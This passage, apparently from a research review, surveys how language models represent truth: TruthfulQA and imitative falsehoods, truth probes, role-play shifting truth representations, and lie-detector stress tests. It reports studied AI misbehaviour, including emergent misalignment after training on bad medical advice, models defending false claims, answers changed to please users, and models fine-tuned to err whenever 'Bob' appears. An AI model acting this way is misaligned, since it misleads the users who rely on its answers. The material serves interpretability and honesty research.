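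To change the estimate of strength, Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages. The larger network normally scored 69.6% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. Adding the difference raised this to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered it to 11.9%.

The effect was larger when each game began with 20 random moves. The network then scored only 16.7%, and adding the difference raised its score to 43.2%. This may be because random moves look like a weak player's, so the network predicted more weak moves. The strength probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. If so, the network could play better than it did, but matched its moves to the low skill that the opening suggested.

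Over 98% of the network's moves were still legal after the edits to strength. Choosing a legal move requires information about the position, so the same internal board seems to support both weak and strong play. A more direct test would be to edit this internal board in games by weak and strong players and check whether the same edit works equally well in both.

Chess is also an easy case because the moves determine the position exactly, so a network can track the board without judging how reliable the player is. The players can see the board, so they rarely hold false beliefs about where the pieces are. The experiment supports the idea that networks store one shared account of undisputed facts, but it provides little evidence about facts on which authors disagree.

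### Games with conflicting rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied networks for which the facts depend on the source. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Chawla and colleagues invented a version in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip, and another in which trapped discs disappear and different moves are legal. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards. They trained eight-layer networks on 20 million sequences from each of two games, without labelling the sequences by game.

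A list of moves that is possible in both games leaves the network unsure which rules apply. The ideal prediction for the next move $x$ after moves $s$ is then

$$P(x \mid s) = P(g_1 \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_1]}{|V_1|} + P(g_2 \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_2]}{|V_2|}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the games, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their sets of legal moves, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the move is legal and 0 otherwise. If the games are equally likely and allow 8 and 10 moves, a move that is legal in both has a probability of 11.25%. A move that is legal only in the first has 6.25%. This is a context-conditioned mixture over rules, and the networks came close to the ideal prediction for each game.

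The networks represented the two games' boards in related ways. Chawla and colleagues used the directions a probe had found for the board in one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using the second game's own directions. This is close to the natural test for shared storage, because a direction learned from one source also controls predictions for another.

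Sharing was less complete when the two games had the same rules but different names for the squares, like the same facts in two languages. The directions for the two boards were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had learned the same structure for both games but represented it in different directions, which looks more like two matching copies than a single store. However, one rotation was enough to translate between them at nearly every layer.

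The networks' representations diverged where the rules conflicted, and more so at squares where conflicts were more likely. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of game to a mechanism in the middle layers. They could change which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening by editing this mechanism, but not by making a comparable control edit. When the two games differed sharply, the network settled on one early instead of maintaining both possibilities.

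The rules of a game are more like beliefs about how the world works than like goals, yet the network selected them by context. It shared what the two sources had in common and used context to select between the parts that differed. Similarly, the earlier arithmetic network computed both true and false answers and selected between them based on the agent's name.

### Authors who want different things

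These experiments leave out differences in goals. Chess players vary in strength, but nearly all are trying to win, which is also why a majority vote over their moves can improve play. The Othello sequences are random legal moves, and the agents in the feedback loops have no aims. An estimate of a player's strength helps predict how well the player will pursue a goal, but not which goal.

One experiment did vary the goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer Transformer trained on the behaviour of agents that pursued different sequences of subgoals in a grid world. The data did not label the subgoals, but linear probes could read the current one from activations deep in the network. The probes became less accurate when the network was trained past 100,000 steps. This shows that prediction can lead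 a network to represent what an agent is currently trying to do. To show that the network stores the subgoal separately from its map of the grid, researchers would also need to change the subgoal and check that the map stays the same.

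## Questions that invite popular errors

Unlike the invented authors, people who write web text make errors that no one has fully listed, so testing a model trained on their text requires questions that people often get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided a set of these questions and became the first systematic test of imitative falsehoods.

### How the test works

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and another asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues tried a first batch on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They used this experience to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model.

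The standard is literal truth about the real world, so an answer that is true only within a story or a tradition, such as that broomsticks are for flying, counts as false. Any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, including "I have no comment". A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering, so graders also recorded whether each answer was informative.

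A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94%. The best model result, 58%, came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that warned against myths. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 87% for the person and 21% for the model. Mistakes in the answer key can't explain gaps this large, because an outside checker disagreed with the key on only 7 of 100 questions, and some of those disagreements were probably the checker's own mistakes.

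### Why larger models scored worse

One of the questions is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror." The next larger model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The third answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

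Only the last of these answers repeats a superstition. The smallest model's answer counts as true because it contains no claim. The table gives the results for the whole test, including three other prompts for the largest model. The last column shows the share of informative answers that are true.

| GPT-3 parameters and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that were true |
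|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |
| 175 billion, chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 31% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 11% |

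With the default prompt, truthfulness fell steadily as the models grew, which researchers call inverse scaling. Larger models scored worse mainly because they gave fewer empty answers. As the last column shows, about four in five informative answers were false at every size.

GPT-Neo/J, a family of openly available models, followed the same pattern. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, was truthful 17 percentage points less often than the smallest, with 125 million. (The paper calls the smallest 60 times smaller, but these counts give a ratio of 48.) Of the largest model's informative answers, 20% were true, compared with 19% of the smallest model's.

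The way Lin and colleagues selected questions also made the decline look steeper. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that they filtered the questions against the largest GPT-3, which lowered that model's score. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the next largest model's 0.258. Both still scored below the smallest model, which had 0.378.

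### Control questions and prompts

A model might answer falsely because a question is worded unusually rather than because it has learned a popular error. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies, and a question about the function of a monkey's paw became one about a monkey's tail. The largest GPT-3 wrote that fortune cookies came from China and that a monkey's paw grants wishes, both of which count as false. It answered both reworded questions correctly.

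Larger models were more truthful on the control questions in every family. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also scored worse on the original questions, even though Lin and colleagues had not filtered the questions against them. Odd wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, though these results don't rule out weaknesses related to a question's meaning.

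The prompts changed only the text before each question, not the model. The default prompt is a list of trivia questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who has instructions to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gives three answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. When asked about the effects of the sweetener aspartame, GPT-3 wrote as the professor that aspartame was not known to cause any health problems. As the conspiracy theorist, it listed cancer, diabetes, autism and several other conditions as effects.

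The rise in true answers from 20.4% to 58.1% with the helpful prompt came mostly from non-answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about 3 points. The chat prompt, which presented the question as part of an online conversation between two users and did not mention truth, raised that share slightly more. The harmful prompt lowered it by 7 points while leaving the model as informative as before. Context therefore clearly affects which errors GPT-3 makes, but these results are weaker evidence that it had learned most of the correct answers and did not give them.

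### Whether the trend lasted

Later models did not always follow the inverse trend. Among Meta's first LLaMA models, which are base models, the larger ones were more truthful. *LLaMA* (2023) reports truthful answers 33% of the time for the model with 7 billion parameters, 47% for 13 billion, and 57% for 65 billion. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 29% to 53%, so the larger models were not simply declining to answer.

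Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found the opposite in Pythia, a set of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models scored lower, and scores also fell as the models trained on more text, fastest in the largest models. The two results are hard to compare directly because LLaMA's developers graded answers the models wrote, whereas Michaelov and Bergen compared the probabilities the models gave to prepared answers. The smallest LLaMA model is also near the top of Pythia's size range, and the training texts differed.

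Some researchers describe the pattern as U-shaped, with scores falling and then recovering as models grow. They sometimes cite *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which found such curves on six of eleven tasks. TruthfulQA was not one of the eleven, so the curves are only indirect evidence about popular errors.

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer model families at two sizes each, in both base and post-trained versions. The table gives the percentage of English answers that a grading model judged truthful.

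| Family and sizes | Smaller base | Larger base | Smaller post-trained | Larger post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) | 43.3% | 44.2% | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 40.9% | 48.0% | 71.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) | 46.0% | 55.7% | 82.9% | 84.0% |

The larger base model scored higher in every family, though only negligibly in Llama 3. Post-training added much more, between 23 and 37 points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise found that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but improved a great deal after training on human feedback.

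In January 2025, the test's creators agreed in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the inverse trend no longer holds even for base models, though they were unsure whether this was also true when models write their own answers. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic assistant, probably performed close to human level on a two-choice version of the test. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an instruction-tuned model gave answers that were both true and informative to 61.1% of the questions, a stricter measure than truthfulness alone. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

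Post-training does not always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that preference training reduced multiple-choice accuracy by an average of 25% in the models it covers. Most of the loss came from the first stage, in which models learn to imitate example responses. This makes sense if post-training makes models more truthful only when the examples and rewards favour truthful answers.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. The post-trained Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was truthful on 79.1% of the questions in English but only 49.8% in Basque. When asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, the models answered that you get two earthworms. Some of the gap may come from weaker understanding of Basque, since several base models had trouble with the questions themselves. Still, a model may not use knowledge in one language that it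 uses in another, which is a failure of constancy and possibly of shared storage.

The end of the inverse trend is consistent with the argument about prediction. A better predictor should match more closely how often people make a given error in a given context. Closer matching makes it less truthful only where the error is the most likely answer. Web text also contains corrections of popular myths, and a larger model may be better at recognising contexts where a correction is likely.

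### Contamination and flaws in the test

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so later models' training data may include its questions and answers. OpenAI did not check GPT-4's human-feedback data for them. Developers may also have trained assistants on similar questions to remove these errors. A high score from a recent assistant is therefore weak evidence of what it would have learned from prediction alone.

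Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) states that, to its authors' knowledge, TruthfulQA was not in LLaMA's training text, and larger LLaMA models still scored better on it. Pythia was trained on The Pile, a text collection released in 2020, before the test existed. Leaked answers are harder to rule out for base models released since 2024.

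Models can also do well on the multiple-choice versions by using patterns in the answers. In the original version, several wrong answers often say much the same thing, so a model can do well by picking the odd one out. The test's creators responded with the version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on half of these pairs, without the questions, and tested it on the other half. The model picked the correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

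This doesn't show that ordinary models use the same shortcut. Nearly all the models that the test's creators tried did better with two choices than with the original longer lists, which the creators took as a sign that the extra options had not been helping the models. But guessing is also easier with two choices, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Tests with written answers avoid the problem of choices but depend on the grader. In the controlled study from 2026, rewording the grader's instructions changed the scores of identical answers by 7 points. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also had people grade 100 answers from some of the models. People judged 73% of the larger post-trained Gemma's English answers truthful, while the grading model judged 84% truthful on the full test. Differences of a few points, such as the one between the two Llama 3 base models, therefore mean little. The gains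 from post-training are much larger, and human grading confirmed the one that Calvo Figueras and colleagues checked, in which the larger Llama 3 rose from 36% to 67%.

### What an imitative falsehood proves

An imitative falsehood shows that training a model to predict text can reward it for repeating an author's error. It doesn't show how much probability the model gives the true answer, because the original test used greedy selection, which always takes the most probable option. Suppose that 55% of the people who answer the mirror question in a certain context mention bad luck and 45% mention broken glass. Under greedy selection, a model that matches these frequencies would always mention bad luck. If the shares were reversed, it would always mention broken glass, though each probability would have changed by only 10 points.

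A model that repeats a myth may still have stored the truth, because it needs both to predict text by people who believe the myth and by people who correct it. A model that had stored only the myth would also answer that breaking a mirror brings "seven years of bad luck", so we can't tell from that answer alone whether a model has stored the truth.

A false answer also does not show that the model represents the correct one internally. If almost everyone in the training text repeats an error, the correct answer may appear too rarely for a model to learn it. Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to recognise truthful types of author. They accept that, on this account, a model could not extend truthfulness to contexts where its training text contained no truthful statements.

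Some false answers on the test don't come from authors' false beliefs. When GPT-3 wrote that broomsticks can be used for flying, it was repeating fiction, and few of the people who wrote such sentences thought they were true. When asked "Are you a human?", it answered "Yes, I am," which was true of almost everyone who had written it but is false of GPT-3. In both cases, the model may have had the right facts but misidentified what kind of text to continue or whose answer to give.

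### Predicting whether a model will be truthful

Joshi and colleagues tested whether Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, determines how truthful to be before it answers. They gave it each TruthfulQA question, recorded its activations as it processed the question, and had a grading model judge its answer. They then trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict, from the activations alone, whether the answer would be true.

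On the other half, the best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, using the 17th layer after Alpaca had processed the whole question. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct, and here it is a weighted average over true and false answers. A probe given only the instruction, which was the same every time, did no better than chance.

The result is modest, with the best probes reaching at most about 70% accuracy. Alpaca gave false answers to about 61% of the questions in a related test, so always predicting a false answer would have been nearly as accurate. The weighted F1 score penalises this strategy, which would score only about 46%.

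The probe may also have detected something simpler than a type of author. Any differences in Alpaca's accuracy between topics don't fully explain the probe's success, because it beat chance in five of the six largest categories. Joshi and colleagues think the activations probably reflect the question's style or a false assumption in it. A question that presupposes a conspiracy could make a false answer likely even if the model doesn't classify the question's author as untruthful.

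### Training on unrelated true answers

A second experiment tested whether Alpaca's truthfulness could change across topics at once. Joshi and colleagues trained it further on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, paired with either true or false answers, then tested it on the remaining 164. The two groups covered unrelated facts. Learning that blood type does not affect personality gives no information about whether one cold day disproves global warming.

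They also trained Alpaca on the same number of questions from two ordinary question-answering collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. If practice at answering questions were enough, this training should have helped too. The first two columns of results in the table cover the 164 held-out questions, and the last covers 83 questions about other misconceptions from the BIG-bench collection.

| Further training | Truthful, by grading model | Truthful, by people | BIG-bench, by people |
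|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training on the true answers raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 39% to 74%, and training on the false ones cut it to 10%. Neither control improved it. Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four fifths, and Alpaca improved even on categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of training. They conclude that the training mostly changed which type of author Alpaca imitates. That would fit their arithmetic experiment, in which a small network had computed both the true and the false answers.

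A simpler possible explanation is that Alpaca learned to contradict the question. As Joshi and colleagues note, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the correct answer is often "no", so this habit would work just as well on unrelated topics. Chandak and colleagues later scored 83% on the test without seeing the questions, which makes this explanation more plausible because it shows that the true and false answers differ in recognisable ways. The controls, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, can't rule it out because training on them would not teach the habit.

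The BIG-bench questions come from a different source, so they help test whether the effects carry over. True answers raised the BIG-bench score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 11 points on each figure. False answers lowered it by 23.5 points, a clear effect. But a model can give false answers without having stored any particular myth, since almost any wrong answer will do for most questions. Giving true answers to unfamiliar questions would be better evidence that a model had stored the truth, but that effect barely carried over.

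Two studies from 2026 give mixed support to the idea that training can bring out knowledge a model already has. In the controlled study, one method gained 7.5 points when its training examples overlapped with the test, but only 1 point when they came from elsewhere. *Beyond Math and Code* found larger gains by rewarding models for facts that reference text supported. Six models improved on TruthfulQA by an average of 9.6 points. In the Qwen3 family, the average gain across five tests of factual knowledge rose with model size, from 4.6 to 11.3 points. The paper conjectures that larger models benefit more because they know more facts to select from, but in the Llama family the smaller model gained more.

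## Internal signs of belief when a model plays a role

A model may answer falsely even if it has stored the truth, so researchers also look for signs of truth and falsehood in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a linear probe that estimates whether a model represents a statement as true. To train one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model and record the activations $h$ at the last token in one layer. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

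$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it. A useful probe must also work on topics that were not in its training data. Researchers often report its success as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

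The choice of layer matters even for simple facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

### What a probe may track besides truth

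True statements are usually more plausible than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth might instead measure how likely the text is. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested this with probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes identified true statements well where truth and likelihood were correlated, but did worse than chance on some data where the two diverged. Models therefore represent something about truth beyond plausibility, although any particular probe may still measure a mix of the two.

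A probe may also pick up a signal that develops simply because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, as Ravfogel and colleagues showed can happen in a small network. In that network, the "true" answer is just the one that appears most often for a given subject, so a common enough myth could produce the same signal as a fact. They found a similar signal in Llama 3 8B, where a linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Pushing the activations in the "true" direction tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after several false sentences. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether such signals reflect truth itself or surface features of truthful authors, such as a formal style.

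Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others. But the probes barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to please a user or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them. A general truth signal therefore exists, but a probe trained only on simple facts may miss it. Pushing activations along the most general direction made answers slightly worse, while directions specific to one kind of truth improved them, so the model may not use the general signal much.

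Context also complicates probe results. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that sentences irrelevant to a claim could still shift its probe score considerably.

### Historical figures and their mistakes

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether a model that speaks as a historical figure also represents that figure's mistakes as true. They chose ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five figures typical of their time, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false claims that it would have accepted and 120 on matching topics that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Since both sets are false, a difference in their probe scores should reflect what the persona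 believed rather than what is true.

The researchers induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, in several ways. The lightest methods were a prompt describing the character and a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the character. A stronger method was fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 answers written in character. The most extensive method, Open Character Training, starts with a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, then trains it further on self-descriptions written as the character.

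The model identified as the character every time with the prompt alone, and 98% of the time after fine-tuning on in-character answers. So if its internal states did not change, this was not because it failed to adopt the role.

Raw probe scores shift with the format of the text and with training, so Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

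Here $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ are the model's average scores for known false and true statements, so a typical falsehood is at 0 and a typical truth at 1. If these averages are −2 and 2, a claim that scores −1 is at 0.25. If training raises its score to −0.8, it moves to 0.30, a lift of 0.05.

They also tested how the model behaved after it asserted a false claim. In one test, the user replied that many experts disagreed, and a grading model recorded whether the first model defended the claim. In another, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

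For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice. This produces emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to bad behaviour on many unrelated topics. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Answers that followed from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
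| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model wrote fluently as Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended 65% of the true claims that the personas would also have accepted, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge.

After Open Character Training, the model also gave lower truth scores to modern facts that people in the persona's era rejected, and it denied facts from after the persona's time 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

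The lifts in the table are not directly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training, measured at layer 30, is how much further the persona's own mistakes moved than matched falsehoods did. The figure for bad medical advice, measured at layer 56, covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. At layer 56, the character-training figure is +0.20, and the medical-advice figure is +0.27 after subtracting the movement of ordinary factual claims. On this closer comparison, deep character training moved the probe about three quarters as far as bad medical advice did.

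The character-training result also depends heavily on the probe. The +0.20 comes from a probe retrained on the new model. The original model's probe gives only +0.04, or +0.39 if its 0 and 1 are reset using the new model's scores. The gap is positive in all three cases, but its size is very uncertain.

### Selective protection

Role-play also had a more selective effect. At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, by 1.61 for truths the persona accepted, 1.88 for falsehoods it would have rejected, and only 0.91 for falsehoods it would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this last group, the persona's mistakes, as protected because their scores fell least. At layer 56, scores for these mistakes fell less than scores for the matched falsehoods for all 15 personas, both with the prompt and after fine-tuning on in-character answers.

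Although the persona's mistakes were protected, the model did not appear to believe them. After training on in-character answers, these mistakes were at 0.43 on the scale from false to true, while truths that the persona accepted were at 0.86. The model also seems to represent what a persona would endorse separately from what is true. A different probe distinguished the persona's mistakes from the matched falsehoods with 95% accuracy, using a direction almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This matches what we would expect from the argument about prediction, with one record of the facts and another of what a particular author accepts.

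Some of the protection does not depend on the persona. With 32 biographical facts about the character in the context, the gap between the two sets of falsehoods was 0.88. The gap was 0.67 with facts about other characters and about 0.35 with unrelated encyclopedia facts.

The probe did help to predict behaviour in the models trained on in-character answers. These models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of claims whose score was one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it held for 14 of the 15 personas, which suggests that the probe measures something relevant to how firmly a model holds a claim.

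### Beliefs after harmful training

Sturgeon and colleagues think that role-play selects a character the model already contains, as the persona selection model also proposes, but that emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. After training on bad medical advice, the probe's output rose most for claims that deny historical atrocities (+0.29), compared with +0.16 for conspiracy theories and +0.01 for ordinary facts.

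When Sturgeon and colleagues matched the training settings and number of examples, a Llama model trained to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3% of her false beliefs, while the model trained on medical advice defended 46% of its false claims. More training therefore does not explain the difference between them.

The high rate of defence is weaker evidence of changed belief than the lift. The 56% in the table covers 13 kinds of claim, including ordinary facts, and the average lift across all 13 is only about +0.11. The model defended false claims even on topics where the probe's reading had hardly changed, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to defend claims. But that tendency can't explain all of it, because the model defended only 35% of true claims.

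The claims also mix beliefs with values. Whether an atrocity happened is a factual question, but calling a dictator a visionary leader mostly expresses approval. A probe trained on facts may not measure the same thing for both kinds of claim. Approval alone doesn't explain the results, though, since claims endorsing violence moved by only +0.03.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found evidence that complicates the idea of a changed worldview. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on one false news fact at a time, using 12 facts for which the model strongly preferred the true version. Every trained model asserted its false fact, but some still represented the true version as true, and those models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When one unusual fact was excluded, the correlation between continued belief in the truth and misalignment was 0.96 on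 one set of test questions.

The effect of training on a false fact also depended on how the training answers were produced. One set came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. Another came from a model given a coherent story about a world in which the fact was true. Training on the second set led to deeper belief but less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Bad behaviour may therefore spread partly because a model learns to assert what it represents as false.

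The two studies can both be right because they tested different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the false fact they had trained the model on, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed claims about history that were not in the medical training. A model could still represent bad medical advice as bad while its representation of historical atrocities shifts.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead translated a middle layer's activations into the words they point towards and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". When Qwen3-8B processed an answer that accepted a false fact from its prompt, these words appeared far more often than when the prompt didn't contain the fact. After the model was trained on documents that treated the fact as true, the increase disappeared for that fact but not for other false facts.

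This result fits the bit-counting argument, in which a claim is worth storing if many documents agree on it, whether or not it is true.

### Truth scores over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B, another post-trained model. They used yes/no questions and recorded the activations at both possible answers. For a set of questions $q_i$ with factual answers $a_i^+$ and non-factual answers $a_i^-$, they computed

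$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score. If the probe gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of −1 for whether sound can travel through a vacuum, that question adds 3 to the margin. A negative total means that the model's representations of factual and non-factual answers have swapped sides.

The results of Lampinen and colleagues' first probe reversed when the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of each real answer. The probe had probably been tracking which answer was expected. They therefore trained new probes on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that tracking the expected answer would no longer work.

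Even these probes reversed on some questions during longer conversations. In one conversation, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions related to each conversation but remained positive for generic facts. The model's answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about the chakra conversation but only from 99% to 95% on generic facts.

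Lampinen and colleagues had replayed both conversations from scripts written elsewhere, formatted as though Gemma had said its part. When they had Gemma take part in a similar conversation about consciousness, the result was much the same.

The margin also swung back and forth in a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few exchanges, the representations matched whichever side the model was playing. In the chakra conversation, adding a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin back towards the facts, but didn't make it clearly positive again. Stored knowledge is unlikely to change this quickly, and the conversation doesn't alter the network's parameters.

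How the text framed the claims also mattered. The margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed more after a story about a language model becoming conscious, but still much less than after the conversation about consciousness. Claims the model has apparently made as itself seem to affect it more than claims it has written as fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying knowledge. They found clear reversals in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but little change in the 4-billion version. It isn't clear whether size itself matters or whether the small model makes less use of a long context.

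### How far the two studies conflict

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts barely change what a model represents as true, while Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can reverse it. But in both studies, claims that belong to the role shifted toward "true" in the model's representations, relative to other claims, and the model's general knowledge mostly stayed intact.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured the change. A margin compares two answers, so it can reverse even if neither answer moves far on a scale from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues emphasised where a false claim ended up on such a scale. But their persona prompt also narrowed the gap between truths and the persona's mistakes by 0.70 in raw score, without making the mistakes appear true.

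The contexts also differed. In Lampinen's conversations, the model had already made many claims like the ones in the test. The persona prompts described a character, and the biographical answers did not state the scientific mistakes that the probes tested. A model therefore had less reason to treat those mistakes as true within the text.

The correct answers to some of the questions that reversed also depend on who is speaking. "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) may have a different correct answer for Gemma than for a character who is conscious in the story, whereas the claim that aether transmits light is false whoever makes it. If the model answers for the character, a reversal on questions about "you" need not mean that its representation of the world has changed. Whether language models are conscious is also disputed, so the chakra conversation is better evidence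 about how the model represents plain falsehoods.

Another possible explanation is that Sturgeon and colleagues took their readings from claims in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's activations at its own answer. This probably isn't the main reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the claims into the model's turn.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested three models, including both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, on answers that the models themselves had written. The models played 15 personas who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers then placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

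To find out why, they built three tests, in which the false answer was more likely than the true one, agreed with a character's private belief, or followed a formatting instruction that the true answer broke. Every existing probe failed at least one. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and was the best at separating truth from falsehood under the personas.

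A model playing a flat-earther seems to still carry information about the shape of the Earth, even when many probes can't find it. The opposite-day training in Lampinen's study removed the confusion between truth and the expected answer, but may have left others, such as between truth and agreement with the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues induced their personas with short prompts, so their result doesn't show that the same probe would still work after a long conversation.

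### Similar tests on base models

Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 had both been post-trained, so a persona's claims competed with learned assistant behavior. A stable truth signal in these models could come partly from training to answer truthfully rather than from learning to predict text.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on base models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models, including Pythia and Llama 2 7B, to answer correctly when the text contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On one task, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

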